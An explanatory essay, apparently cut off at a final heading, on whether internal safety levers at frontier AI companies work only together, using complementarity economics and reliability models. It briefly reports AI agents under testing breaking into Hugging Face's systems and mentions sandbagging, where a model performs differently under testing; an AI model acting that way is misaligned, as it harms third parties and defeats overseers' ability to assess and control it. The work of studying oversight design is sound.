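# Do safety reforms inside AI companies work only in combination?

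## Safety levers and the decisions they are meant to change

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of what such models can currently do. Some of the abilities that make these models useful also make them dangerous. For example, a model that can help a researcher with biology may also be able to help a novice make a weapon. So before each release, someone at the company has to decide whether the model is safe enough and what protections it needs.

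Many developers have published a document, usually called a frontier safety policy, that sets out which capabilities would make a model dangerous, how the company will test for them and what it will do if it finds them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had one by December 2025, and California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with one. All twelve policies include some intention to set up internal or external oversight, and nine include conditions for holding back a release.

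A company can adopt a policy like this without changing its structure. The manager who wants to launch may still control the testers' funding and decide what the directors hear. Proposals for structural reform aim to change such arrangements. Each change meant to make the company's decisions safer, such as a veto, a budget rule or a reporting line, is called a safety lever. The dispute is over whether one lever does much good without the others.

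### From testing to board review

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes fairly clearly how a decision moves through the company. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework by August 2026, but OpenAI's November description of its procedures, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), still includes the same advisory group and board committee.

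OpenAI first tests its models for three kinds of dangerous capability (biological and chemical, cyber, and the ability to speed up AI research itself) and sets two thresholds for each. A model reaches the "High" threshold in biology if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. It reaches "Critical" if, among other things, it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI promises not to deploy a High model until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. For a Critical model, it also wants safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model.

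Deciding whether a model has crossed one of these thresholds takes more judgement than the definitions suggest. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document of May 2026, covers the company's duties under Californian and European law. Under this framework, staff first run tests with scores fixed in advance. Some tests can help rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, but a score at the fixed level does not prove that it has. Staff therefore consider other evidence, such as findings from experts who try to draw out dangerous behaviour, before making what OpenAI calls a "holistic judgment".

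All of this takes people, time and computing power, and so do the safeguards that follow. Constantin put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. The lever at this step is a **protected budget**, which gives safety work money, staff and computing power that the managers under scrutiny cannot cut. It can change the outcome because a team with more resources can find problems that a hurried team would miss.

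The results then go to advisers. At OpenAI, these are the Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal leaders from several parts of the company. When OpenAI announced the framework's second version, it said the group may recommend approval, ask for further evaluation or call for stronger protections. It matters whom the advisers answer to, because their advice rests on judgement, and even honest advisers can lean towards their boss's launch date when the decision is close.

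With an **independent reporting line**, safety staff report to someone other than the managers whose decisions they assess. This changes who hears their advice and who rates their work. **Removal protection** limits who may dismiss or demote safety staff and on what grounds, which makes it less risky for them to give unwelcome advice. The *Frontier Governance Framework* contains no rule on removal protection or on a protected budget.

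OpenAI's leadership can then approve or reject the advisory group's recommendations. If the release goes ahead, the company documents why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning might stop holding. The lever here is a **release veto**, the right of a named person or body to stop the release or deployment of a model. A veto held outside management lets its holder block a release that management wants, rather than only advise against it. The veto can be limited to certain cases. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of Anthropic's policy, describes a conditional version in which the company needs the approval of its board and of a separate trust when it justifies going ahead partly on the ground that its model adds little to risks that exist anyway.

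How much a veto can do depends on what counts as a release. OpenAI distinguishes research, in which models run in closed-off environments called sandboxes, from use by its own employees and from release to the public. It requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. A veto over public release alone can't prevent harm at the earlier stages. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were still being tested broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

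**Board oversight** means that directors, or a committee of them, review management's safety decisions and can call management to account for them. At OpenAI this is the job of the Safety and Security Committee, which the company undertook to make independent in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). Directors work part-time and depend on the information that reaches them, so they also need **information rights**, meaning an enforceable right for a board or other overseer to see documents, test results and staff without management's permission. In its November description, OpenAI wrote that its safety determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the committee. This wording doesn't specify which determinations get that far or who chooses them. Anthropic has gone some way towards a firmer rule for its own overseer, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. In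 the notes to its policy, Anthropic (2026) records a formal requirement to brief the Trust regularly.

Somebody then has to carry out the decision. Suppose the board allows a release on condition that the company monitors every use of the model for signs of a cyberattack. Three more levers concern whether the company does this monitoring and whether anyone finds out if it does not.

- **Internal audit** is a unit inside the company that checks its controls and reports to the board. The nearest thing in the *Frontier Governance Framework* is a commitment to ongoing legal and compliance reviews.
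- **Protection for whistleblowers** is a rule against punishing employees who report a danger or a breach, together with a channel for the report. Anthropic, for example, offers its staff an anonymous channel for suspected violations of its safety policy.
- **Outside audit** hands the checking to people whom the company does not employ, with enough access to reach their own view.

In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements for outside audits with four assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the assessors may see source code, training data, monitoring systems and unfinished versions of models, as each assessment requires, and may talk to OpenAI's researchers. By Apollo's account, which the commentator thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo cannot publish what it learns from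 employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can, however, tell readers that OpenAI declined to attest.

### How a lever can change nothing

The claim examined here is that some of these levers work only in bundles, meaning sets of levers that a company adopts together. On this view, a lever's marginal value (what adding it changes, given the levers already in place) may be close to zero when a company adopts it alone and large when the right other levers are present. Economists call two such levers complements, because each is worth more when the other is present. A hollow reform is a lever that exists on paper but changes almost nothing because it lacks something it depends on.

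This can happen because nobody uses the lever. A head of safety might have a veto over releases but report to the executive in charge of launches, who can dismiss her. Since she could be dismissed for using the veto, she may decide to save it for a worse case, and then do the same the next time. A veto that works can also leave a record with no refusals, because managers who expect a refusal fix the model before they submit it. To tell the two situations apart, an outsider would have to know whether models changed before they reached the decision, which the number of refusals does not show.

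A lever can also be used regularly and still do little because the person using it has bad information. Tests of AI models tend to underestimate what a model can do, because testers may not try hard enough to bring out its abilities. For this reason, OpenAI treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's abilities. Only seven of the twelve policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* include an intention to guard against such underestimates. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under its own policy in 2024, it found that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step before it answers. Anthropic thought a serious underestimate was unlikely, and it may have been right. But a director who had voted on those results could not have known that the techniques were missing unless someone mentioned it.

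Better technique does not entirely remove the problem. By February 2026 Anthropic was reporting that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automated AI research, and that doing so took assessments "more subjective than we would like". OpenAI's framework also accounts for the possibility of sandbagging, in which a model performs differently in tests than it would in real conditions.

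A safety decision may also not be fully carried out. The board may attach a condition to a release, and a team under deadline may apply it to most of the product and leave the rest for later. Or management may hold back the public version while employees go on using the model for daily work, which works less well if the danger comes from the model itself rather than from misuse by outsiders. In its 2024 review, Anthropic found that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after the deadline in its policy. It judged the risk minimal, explained that the delay had improved the tests, and lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six. The lapse was minor, but it shows that such failures come to light when somebody compares what the policy required with what people did.

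These failures need different remedies. A bigger testing budget won't help a veto holder who fears for her job, and protection from removal won't help one who is unafraid but looking at the wrong test results. Either may also give a sound order and have nobody to check that engineers followed it. If a company has all these weaknesses, fixing only one may not change its releases, which is the main reason to think the levers work only in combination.

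### The case for adding levers one at a time

The rival view is that each lever adds some safety by itself, and that several imperfect levers back each other up. Engineers call this defence in depth. OpenAI applies it to technical safeguards, using several layers of protection so that if one fails, the others may still prevent the harm, limit it or raise an alarm.

The argument is quite plausible when applied to a company's structure. An internal audit unit may go easy on a powerful executive, but an outside assessor with no career at the company may catch what the unit let pass. If a confidentiality clause keeps the assessor from publishing what an employee said, the employee may be able to report it herself through a protected channel. Such levers are substitutes, meaning each adds less when the other is present because their functions partly overlap. On this view, a company gains the most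 from its first lever, which is close to the opposite of what the bundle claim implies.

Weak levers may also do more than the example of the frightened veto holder suggests. Some dangers are obvious even with a small testing budget, and a poorly supported veto could be enough in those cases. Having to write down why a risk is acceptable makes careless decisions somewhat harder, even if no one outside management reads the document at the time. Companies also seldom agree to everything at once, so a reformer who insists on every reform together may get none of them. A reformer who accepts a whistleblower channel this year can still ask for information rights next year.

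Those who favour bundles can reply that levers back each other up only if they fail for different reasons. One executive who controls the safety team's budget, its members' careers and the papers that go to the board can weaken a veto, a reporting line and board oversight at once, and then the three levers give little more protection than one. They can add that a hollow reform can do harm, since directors and officials who believe that a working veto exists may look less closely themselves.

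The two views differ most clearly on what happens when a company adopts only one lever. If levers mostly serve as backups for each other, the company's decisions should become somewhat safer. If they mostly depend on each other, its releases should change little, though the company can now cite a reform.

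## What economists mean by complementary practices

Economists have a test for whether two practices depend on each other, and it takes four numbers. Call the practices A and B, and let v be the value an organisation gets from a given combination of them. For a manufacturer, v could be yearly profit. For an AI developer's safety levers it would have to be something like the harm that better decisions prevent. Nobody can measure that well, but the reasoning still helps to show what each side of the dispute is claiming. A and B are complements if

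v(both) − v(A alone) − v(B alone) + v(neither) > 0.

The formula is easier to read with two terms moved across:

v(both) − v(B alone) > v(A alone) − v(neither).

The left side is what A adds when B is already in place, and the right side is what A adds by itself. If the four-term sum is negative, the practices are substitutes, and if it is zero, they are independent. Milgrom and Roberts (1994), in *Complementarities and Systems*, take this broad definition of complements from the economist Francis Edgeworth. The definition applies even to practices that cannot vary by small amounts, such as a veto that a company either has or lacks.

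If one practice makes another more valuable, the second always makes the first more valuable too. Suppose a testing budget alone is worth 5, because managers fix some of the problems that testers find, while a veto alone is worth 0, because its holder has no test results to act on. Together they are worth 10. The veto therefore adds 5 with the budget and 0 without it, while the budget adds 10 with the veto and 5 without it. Each raises the other's value by 5, even though only the veto is worth nothing alone.

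### Four pairs of practices

The table below sets v(neither) at 0 and shows four ways in which a pair of practices can behave.

| Case | A alone | B alone | Both | Result of the test | What A adds after B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complements that each help alone | 3 | 3 | 10 | 4 | 7 |
| Hollow reforms | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| A reform that harms alone | −2 | 0 | 10 | 12 | 10 |
| Substitutes | 6 | 6 | 8 | −4 | 2 |

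If A and B are worth 3 each alone and 10 together, a reformer who wins only A still gains 3, so she has no reason to turn it down. Having A also raises the value of adding B from 3 to 7. If each is worth 0 alone and the two are worth 10 together, she gains nothing until she has both.

When the values are −2, 0 and 10, winning only A leaves her worse off. The same can happen with business practices. AcaWiki's *Beyond the productivity paradox*, a summary of work by Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt, reports that firms combining computers with decentralised work were about 5% more productive than firms with neither. It also reports that firms could end up worse off if they bought computers without changing the work.

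When two practices are substitutes, most of the benefit comes from whichever is adopted first. If each yields a benefit of 6 alone and the two together yield 8, the second adds only 2.

The first three pairs all pass the test for complements, but only one consists of two reforms that are each worth almost nothing alone. The test compares what reform A adds with and without reform B, but doesn't show whether A adds much in either case. So saying that safety reforms are complements is a weaker claim than saying they work only in combination. The stronger claim also requires evidence that each reform is worth almost nothing alone. People who argue informally for bundles often skip this step. They explain why a veto would work better with a protected budget, then conclude that a veto without one is useless.

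Passing the test doesn't show that the pair is worth having either. If each practice alone is worth −5 and the two together are worth 0, the result is 10, the same as for the hollow reforms, but a firm gains nothing by adopting both instead of neither. Porter and Siggelkow (2008), in *Contextuality Within Activity Systems and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage*, describe a real pair roughly like this. Peter Cappelli and David Neumark found that job rotation and self-managed teams complemented each other, but each lowered labour productivity alone, and the overall effect was insignificant.

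### From two practices to many

Two practices allow four combinations, but nine allow 512. The condition that extends the test to all of them is supermodularity. Let x and y be any two sets of practices that a firm could adopt. The value v is supermodular if

v(x ∪ y) + v(x ∩ y) ≥ v(x) + v(y),

where x ∪ y contains every practice found in either set and x ∩ y contains only those found in both. If x is A alone and y is B alone, then x ∪ y is both practices and x ∩ y is neither. The condition then turns back into the test for two practices, except that it allows ties.

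Milgrom and Roberts explain that a set of practices can be tested for complementarity two at a time, holding the others fixed, as long as each pair passes under every combination of the others. Three practices make three pairs, and each pair needs one check with the third practice present and one with it absent, or six in all. Nine practices make 36 pairs, each with 128 possible combinations of the other seven, or 4,608 checks. Nobody will observe that many combinations at AI companies, so the case for a large bundle has to rest on arguments about how particular practices work.

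If the condition holds, pulling all the levers together adds at least as much as the sum of what each adds alone. For example, three levers that each add 1 alone will add at least 3 together. The condition doesn't limit how much a single lever can add.

To count as complements, two practices must reinforce each other whatever the firm's other practices are, which is quite a demanding requirement. Porter and Siggelkow give the example of a clothing chain like Gap. Daily deliveries are nearly pointless if shops order stock once a week, but useful if they order daily. Frequent ordering and frequent delivery are therefore complements only if the shops have a system that tracks sales as they happen, because otherwise staff lack the information they need to order every day. Two practices can even be complements in one firm and substitutes in another. Likewise, an argument about how two safety levers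 interact, such as a veto and a budget, may hold at a company whose directors see accurate test results and fail at one whose directors don't.

Practices with the same label can also differ. Steve Postrel, commenting on Klein's blog post *Complementaries in the Age of the App* (2012), objected that researchers usually observe whether a firm has teams or incentive pay, and that each of these contains an unknown mixture of the factors that matter. His remark was informal and about work in progress, but it applies fairly well to safety reforms. An "independent reporting line" could mean a weekly meeting with the board's chair at one developer and little more than a line on an organisation chart at another.

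### Why practices cluster and firms get stuck

Milgrom and Roberts developed these ideas to explain a change in factories. In *The Economics of Modern Manufacturing* (1990), they model the shift from mass production to flexible firms that make many products, emphasise quality and respond quickly to the market.

Suppose flexible machines become cheaper and such a factory buys more of them. It can then switch between products at lower cost, which makes a wider product range more profitable. A wider range makes workers who can do several jobs more useful, so the firm trains its workers more broadly. The wider range and broader training make flexible machines more valuable, so the firm buys more of them than it would have for the lower price alone.

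When one of a set of complementary practices becomes cheaper, the best level of every other practice rises or stays the same, and the changes reinforce each other. Firms therefore tend to have most of the old set of practices or most of the new one. This clustering doesn't prove that the practices are complements, since firms also copy fashions, which is one difficulty for statistical tests. The idea has become a standard part of the economics of organisations, and *Complementarity in Organizations* (Brynjolfsson and Milgrom, 2012) is the chapter on it in *The Handbook of Organizational Economics*.

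The same property can trap a firm. If a firm has neither practice in the pair with values of −2, 0 and 10, the manager responsible for A will correctly calculate that adopting it alone would lose 2, and the manager responsible for B that adopting it alone would gain nothing. Neither manager makes a change, so the firm never gets the 10. Economists call its position a local maximum, meaning that no small change improves it although a large one would. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Matrix of Change*, which presents a planning tool based partly on Milgrom and Roberts's work, illustrates this with the old proverb "you can't cross a chasm in two steps."

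A firm that changes one practice without changing its complements can do itself damage. In the early 1990s the clothing company Liz Claiborne began to let department stores reorder individual items and promised delivery within two weeks. Siggelkow (2002), in *Misperceiving Interactions Among Complements and Substitutes*, explains that the company's contract manufacturers in the Far East could not produce to order and that the company had invested little in information technology. Because it had changed only the reordering rule, it built up a large stock of clothes and had to write much of it off. The accounting system did not report what the stock was costing, so management found out late.

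Reordering may well have been a good idea as part of a different system, but a manager who saw only the write-offs could easily have concluded that it was a bad one. Milgrom and Roberts worry that when reformers can't change everything at once, as is often the case, performance will get worse and the firm will abandon the plan before the remaining parts are in place. In a passage that Klein quotes, they write that changing only a few elements "may even have negative payoffs".

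In 1995 they applied the theory to Lincoln Electric, an American welding equipment manufacturer well known for paying its workers by output. In a description for job applicants, the company lists piecework pay for all production work, a profit-sharing bonus and an elected advisory board that has given employees direct access to senior management since 1914. According to strategy+business' *The Enduring Management Wisdom of Lincoln*, managers and salaried workers take pay cuts in bad times and have to look for ways to get hourly workers back to full-time work.

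These practices could support one another. A worker paid by the piece may hold back because she fears that if she speeds up, the company will cut the rate per piece or there will soon be too little work to go round. An advisory board lets her raise complaints about rates. Managers who lose pay in a downturn have their own reasons to find her work. The profit-sharing bonus rewards her for things that piecework doesn't, such as helping a colleague. A competitor that copied only the piecework would give its workers the incentive to produce more, but they would still have reasons to hold back.

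Some of what makes the system work is hard to copy at any speed. strategy+business attributes the difficulty partly to trust the company earned over decades by keeping to its practices in good times and bad. Removal protection at an AI developer could also depend on trust, and may change little until safety staff have seen somebody give unwelcome advice and keep her job.

### When one reform leads to another

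In 1991, Milgrom, Qian and Roberts drew a more encouraging implication from the same mathematics that seems to favour changing everything at once. If practice A makes practice B more valuable, a firm that adopts A then has more reason to adopt B.

Suppose A and B are worth 3 each alone and 10 together, as in the first case in the table, and that each costs 4 to keep up. A firm with neither practice won't adopt just one, since it would pay 4 to gain 3. If a law then requires A, adding B is worth 7 and still costs 4, so the firm adopts B voluntarily and ends up with a net gain of 2. If the legislature later repeals the law, the firm will keep both practices, because dropping either one would save 4 and lose 7.

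Milgrom and Roberts consider a firm that makes its choices afresh in each period, where doing more in one period raises the return to doing more in the next. Once the firm has moved to doing more across the whole system, it will never go back to doing less unless something outside disturbs it. The result also holds in reverse. A company that drops one safety practice has less reason to keep the others, so dropping one could lead it to drop the rest.

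A reform that achieves nothing by itself can also create momentum. Suppose A alone is worth 0, B alone is worth 0, and the two together are worth 10. Once A exists, adding B is worth 10. Showing that reforms are complements therefore doesn't settle whether to wait for both or start with one, because complementarity supports either choice. It gives a reason to wait, since A does little without B, and a reason to start with A, since B then does a lot.

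If A causes losses until B arrives, the firm may give up on A. A gap of a few months might be tolerable, but after three years a new manager could have scrapped A because it never seemed to work. Some delay is normal, though. *Learning, Complementarities, and Asynchronous Use of Technology*, a working paper, shows that if a firm needs time to learn to use one input, it is usually better off buying the others later, because they would otherwise sit underused. *The Diffusion of Modern Manufacturing Practices* (1997) finds that complementarities in the clothing industry may emerge over time instead of all at once. An AI developer that hires testers a year before it creates a veto may be giving them time to learn the job.

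Who gains from the missing practice matters even more. In the example of the compulsory reform, the firm chooses B because it gets the benefit, but inside a real company, the person who controls B may have quite different interests. Milgrom and Roberts extend the momentum result to several decision-makers, but only if each person's return to doing more doesn't fall when the others do more.

An executive who controls the testing budget and wants to launch on time may not meet this condition. Protecting the budget does him little harm while he can overrule the testers, but once there is a veto, their findings can stop his launch. Suppose that each reform alone has a safety value of 3 and the two together have a value of 10, while his loss is 1 from either alone and 6 from both. Once the veto exists, protecting the budget adds 7 to safety instead of 3, but it adds 5 to his loss instead of 1.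 The reforms are complements for safety but substitutes for him, so if the decision is his, the first reform makes the second less likely.

His interests could also favour the second reform. Suppose the veto holder refuses to approve any model until the tests are finished, and the testers are short of staff. Giving the testers more money may then be the quickest way to get a launch approved. In that case the veto gives the person who would otherwise resist the budget a reason to support it. Which of these happens depends on details such as whether missing evidence delays a release or lets it through.

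Outside pressure can also fade. If a company adopted its first lever after a scandal, critics may decide that is enough and move on, leaving the company with less reason to adopt the second. In Milgrom and Roberts's model, an outside disturbance like this can end the momentum.

A central decision-maker, such as a board or a legislature, can help when the people who control the separate practices have no reason to move. It doesn't have to get every detail right. In the passage that Klein quotes, Milgrom and Roberts say that coordinating just the general direction of change can make the problem much easier and still keep most of the benefits. A board could commit the company to a veto, a budget and a reporting line, and let each arrive when it is ready. (Which should come first is a separate question.)

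### What it costs to misjudge the interaction

All of this assumes that people know which practices are complements. Liz Claiborne's managers apparently didn't, and Siggelkow built a model to find out how much such mistakes cost. In it, a manager chooses how much to invest in two activities, A and B, and the firm's payoff is

A + B + αAB − A² − B².

The squared terms are the costs of investing. The number α is the strength of the interaction, positive for complements and negative for substitutes. The manager's best choice is to invest 1/(2 − α) in each activity, but she may be wrong about α and can only use the value she believes.

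Siggelkow finds that the same mistake about how strongly two activities interact does more harm when they are complements than when they are equally strong substitutes. Suppose a manager overestimates how much two complements, A and B, reinforce each other. She invests too much in A, which makes B look more valuable, so she invests too much in B as well. That makes A look better again and amplifies her first error. With substitutes, investing too much in A makes B look less valuable, which dampens the error.

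For example, suppose the manager ignores the interaction and invests as if α were 0. If α is really 1 (complements), the firm's payoff is 0.75 instead of the best possible 1, a loss of 0.25. If α is really −1 (substitutes), the payoff is 0.25 instead of about 0.33, a loss of about 0.083. The loss is three times as large for complements, but so is the best possible payoff, so this particular mistake loses exactly 25% of the best possible payoff in both cases.

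Siggelkow also considers two managers who each control one activity. If the activities are complements, the firm does better on average when the managers make independent mistakes about how the activities interact (α) than when they share the same wrong belief. Milgrom and Roberts find that errors do less harm when everyone makes the same one, but they consider a different kind of error. Their managers set practices too high or too low, and practices that are all slightly too high still fit together. Siggelkow's managers misunderstand how the practices fit together, and a shared misunderstanding pushes every choice the same way. So a company may want its safety practices to follow one plan, while having people with different views check the reasoning behind it.

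A manager can also get the sign of α wrong, mistaking complements for substitutes or the reverse. In Siggelkow's formula, if α is 1 and she believes it is −1, she invests far too little and loses about 0.44. If α is −1 and she believes it is 1, she invests three times the optimal amount in each activity and loses about 1.33. Mistaking substitutes for complements leads to the larger loss here because costs rise steeply when she overinvests.

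That ranking depends on being able to invest a little more or a little less, and Siggelkow warns that his results may not carry over to settings with sudden jumps. Many safety levers are closer to all-or-nothing choices. Suppose again that each lever costs 4. If each lever is worth 0 alone and the two together are worth 10, a reformer who thinks they are substitutes will adopt only one. She ends up with −4 instead of a net gain of 2, a loss of 6. If each lever is worth 6 alone and the two together are worth 8, a reformer who thinks each is worthless alone will insist on both. She ends up with 0 instead of 2, a loss of 2. With these numbers, overlooking a complementarity does more damage than wrongly assuming one.

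The comparison changes if the levers are cheaper. If each costs 1, either one alone is worth 6 and both together are worth 8, then adopting both is the best choice. A reformer who wrongly believes the levers work only in combination loses nothing if she can get both. But if the company offers only one and she refuses it, she gives up a net gain of 5.

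## When levers depend on each other and when they back each other up

Whether two safety levers are complements or substitutes depends largely on where they act in the process that stops a release. A simple model can illustrate this, but its probabilities are invented because nobody has measured the real ones, so it can't show how safe any company is.

### Five steps to a stopped release

Five things have to happen for a company to stop the release of a dangerous model. Somebody has to find the hazard, and staff have to report it without understating it. The report has to reach a body with the authority to stop the release, that body has to decide to stop it, and the rest of the company has to obey. Each lever strengthens one or more of these steps.

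| Step | Levers that strengthen it |
|---|---|
| 1. Testers find the hazard | Protected budget, outside audit |
| 2. Staff report it undiluted | Independent reporting line, removal protection, whistleblower protection |
| 3. The report reaches a body entitled to stop the release | Information rights, board oversight |
| 4. That body decides to stop it | Release veto held outside management, removal protection for the veto holder |
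| 5. The company obeys the order | Internal audit, outside audit, whistleblower protection |

The chance of stopping a dangerous release is the probability that each step succeeds once the earlier steps have succeeded, multiplied across all five steps. If each probability is 0.9, the result is 0.59, so even a company that is good at every step lets through about four in ten dangerous releases.

Suppose that management makes the decision at step four and would stop a dangerous release only one time in ten. A veto held by someone outside management raises that chance from 0.1 to 0.9. In a company where the other four steps each work with probability 0.9, the veto raises the overall chance of stopping the release from 0.07 to 0.59, a gain of 0.52. In a company where they each work with probability 0.3, it raises the overall chance from 0.0008 to 0.007, a gain of less than 0.01. The veto makes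 a stop nine times as likely in both companies, but the second company would still almost never stop the release.

Levers on the same path are therefore complements by the economists' four-number test. Suppose a company's chance of success is 0.3 at finding the hazard, 0.1 at the decision and 0.9 at each of the other three steps. It stops 2% of dangerous releases. A protected budget that raises the first step to 0.9 brings this to 7%, a veto that raises the decision step to 0.9 brings it to 20%, and the two together bring it to 59%. The test gives 0.35, which is clearly positive. But the veto alone adds 0.17, so it isn't a hollow reform here.

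How hollow it gets depends on how many of the other steps are weak.

| Other steps at 0.3 (the rest at 0.9) | What the veto adds |
|---|---|
| None | 0.52 |
| One | 0.17 |
| Two | 0.06 |
| Three | 0.02 |
| Four | 0.006 |

The veto loses two-thirds of its value if one other step is weak, and almost nine-tenths if two are. So a lever is nearly worthless alone only if several other steps are weak, or if one of them hardly ever succeeds.

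The multiplication also makes gradual reform look worse than it is. Suppose all five steps start at 0.3 and the company raises one a year to 0.9. The chance of stopping a dangerous release rises from 0.2% to 0.7%, 2%, 7%, 20% and then 59%. After three years the company would still be letting through 93% of dangerous releases, and two-thirds of the improvement comes in the last year, whichever step it raises last.

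### A second path

Engineers say that components are in series if all of them have to work, and in parallel if only one has to. The five steps are in series. An outside regulator with its own testers and the power to forbid a release would add a second path in parallel, so a release would go ahead only if both paths failed. If each of the regulator's five steps also works with probability 0.9, each path fails with probability 0.41. If the regulator's failures are also independent of the company's, the chance of a stop is 1 − 0.41 × 0.41, or 0.83. The two paths are substitutes, because the regulator adds only 0.24 to the chance of a stop when the company's path is in place, compared with 0.59 when it is not.

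How much the two paths overlap depends on how good they are. If the company's own steps were all at 0.3, the regulator would add the full 0.59. A backup adds most when the first path is weakest, whereas a lever on the same path usually adds little when the other steps are weak. So a reformer who thinks a company's internal process is hopeless has little reason to add a single lever to it, but good reason to build a path outside it.

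Some safeguards that look like separate paths depend on the same step. Gregoire's *The application of Defence in Depth in nuclear security* points out that the barriers around a nuclear site may look like independent layers, but each one only detects or delays an intruder, so all of them need somebody to respond. Similarly, an AI company's internal testers, whistleblower channel and outside assessor could all send their findings to the same reluctant executive. In the five-step model, adding an equally good assessor to back up only the first step raises that step's chance of success from 0.9 to 0.99. The chance of a stop rises from 0.59 to 0.65, much less than it would with a full second path.

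But links between the paths can help a great deal. Suppose a concern that stalls on one path can continue from the same point on the other, so that a company tester whose managers ignore her can take her finding to the regulator. In the ideal case, every step has a backup, each step succeeds with probability 0.99, and the chance of a stop rises from 0.83 to 0.95. Whistleblower protection and information rights may therefore be worth more as links between paths than as parts of a single path.

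The nuclear industry has tried to design institutions along these lines. In *Ensuring Robust National Nuclear Safety Systems* (2017), INSAG, a group of experts who advise the International Atomic Energy Agency, extends defence in depth from equipment to organisations. It recommends that a plant's operator have internal safety oversight outside the line of managers who run the plant, and a board that challenges executives on safety. If the operator fails, the regulator can stop its operations, and if both fail, the public and its representatives can apply political pressure. INSAG wants these systems to be independent of each other but open to each other. It also says that all of them must be in place and robust, so nuclear practice offers little support for relying on any one lever.

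### How engineers measure dependence

To decide which part of a system to improve, engineers can use a measure called Birnbaum importance, which the statistician Z. W. Birnbaum introduced in 1969. Let R be the probability that the whole system works and pᵢ the probability that component i works. The importance of component i is

∂R/∂pᵢ,

the rate at which the whole system becomes more reliable as that component does. For components in series, it equals the reliabilities of all the other components multiplied together. *Operation comfort vs. the importance of system components* (2021) has an example with three components in series, whose reliabilities are 0.95, 0.99 and 0.96. The system works with probability 0.90, and the importances come to 0.95, 0.91 and 0.94. The least reliable component has the highest importance.

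If the decision step works with probability 0.1 and each of the other four steps with probability 0.9, the decision has an importance of 0.66 and each of the others 0.07. A small improvement to the decision therefore does about nine times as much good as an equal improvement to any other step. With parallel paths, improving the better one does more good. If one path works with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.4, their importances are 0.6 and 0.2, because a path makes a difference only when the other fails, and the worse path fails more often.

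A second measure, joint reliability importance, shows how two components interact. It is the rate at which the importance of one changes as the other becomes more reliable, or ∂²R/∂pᵢ∂pⱼ. For independent components it equals

R(1,1) − R(1,0) − R(0,1) + R(0,0),

where 1 means that a component certainly works and 0 that it certainly fails. This is the four-number test again, and engineers read its sign as economists do. Dewan and Jain, in *Joint reliability importance of series-parallel systems*, who credit the measure to Hong and Lie (1993), work it out for systems that combine both arrangements. They find that it is never negative for two components unless they belong to the same parallel group.

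The joint importance of the first and fourth steps is 0.73 when the other three are at 0.9. The joint importance of the two whole paths, each treated as one component, is −1. Levers on the same path remain complements after a regulator arrives, but each matters less. The veto adds 0.52 without the regulator's path and only 0.21 with it.

Hong and Lie assumed that components fail independently. In *Joint reliability-importance of components* (1995), Armstrong showed that similar results hold when failures depend on each other, although the values are harder to calculate. For backups, this dependence can be the most important factor.

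### When backups fail together

Suppose the second path is also inside the company, through a board committee with its own testers. The executive who controls the first path also controls the committee's funding and what it can see. If he disables both paths together with probability 0.3, the pair stops a dangerous release with probability 0.7 × 0.83, or 0.58. That is no better than the 0.59 from a single path he can't disable.

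The committee helps, since the chance would be 0.41 if the first path were the only one and he controlled it. But while he controls every path, the chance can't rise above 0.7, however many paths the company adds. Removing his control over the two existing paths would add 0.25, more than the committee does. An outside path he couldn't control would add as much as the committee even if it worked only 29% of the time, about half as often as the committee works when he doesn't interfere.

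Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, make the same point about technical safeguards. Suppose a developer has ten techniques, any one of which is enough to prevent harm, and each fails with probability 0.1. If they fail independently, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If they always fail together, the chance is still 0.1, and nine of the techniques add nothing. They compared seven ways of training or designing AI systems to be safe and tentatively concluded that many of their weaknesses are shared. They argue that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails in different conditions from the rest over one that fails less often but in the same conditions. The outside path that works 29% of the time is attractive for the same reason.

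A shared cause need not be a person who controls both safeguards. Aviation and spaceflight have several well-documented examples, which Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, collects:

- In 1982 a British Airways Boeing 747 flew through volcanic ash and lost all four engines. The industry had thought this so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of it as an instrument fault.
- In 1996 the guidance computer of the Ariane 5 rocket shut down because its software had produced a number too large for it to handle. Control passed to an identical backup, which shut down milliseconds later for the same reason.
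- On a Lockheed L-1011 with three engines, the same maintenance staff had checked all three and left the same seals out of each.

Backups at an AI developer could fail in the same way as each other, as the two computers did. Two teams that use the same tests can miss the same ability in a model. Hiring different people may not fully solve this. Downer notes that separate design teams tend to arrive at similar designs if they share a professional culture and receive the problem in the same form. Experiments suggest that different designs are safer than identical copies, but less safe than truly independent ones would be. The people who test AI models for a developer and those who test them for a regulator may well have similar training, and perhaps the same former colleagues.

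Some hazards are also hard for everyone to catch. Suppose each step has a 0.9 chance of working on the half of dangerous models that are obviously dangerous, but only a 0.3 chance on the half that are dangerous in subtle ways. One path would stop 30% of dangerous releases. Two independent paths with that success rate would together stop about 50%, but these two would stop only 42% because they tend to miss the same models.

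The shared cause can even be a belief. Before the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan had an advanced nuclear industry and an experienced regulator, and international reviewers had examined its regulatory system in 2007. INSAG concludes that this was not enough, partly because people throughout the system assumed the plants were safe and tended not to question their safety. This belief could weaken the safeguards without any executive disabling them. An independent reporting line wouldn't have helped, since staff who think a plant is safe have nothing alarming to report.

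### Can another safeguard make things worse?

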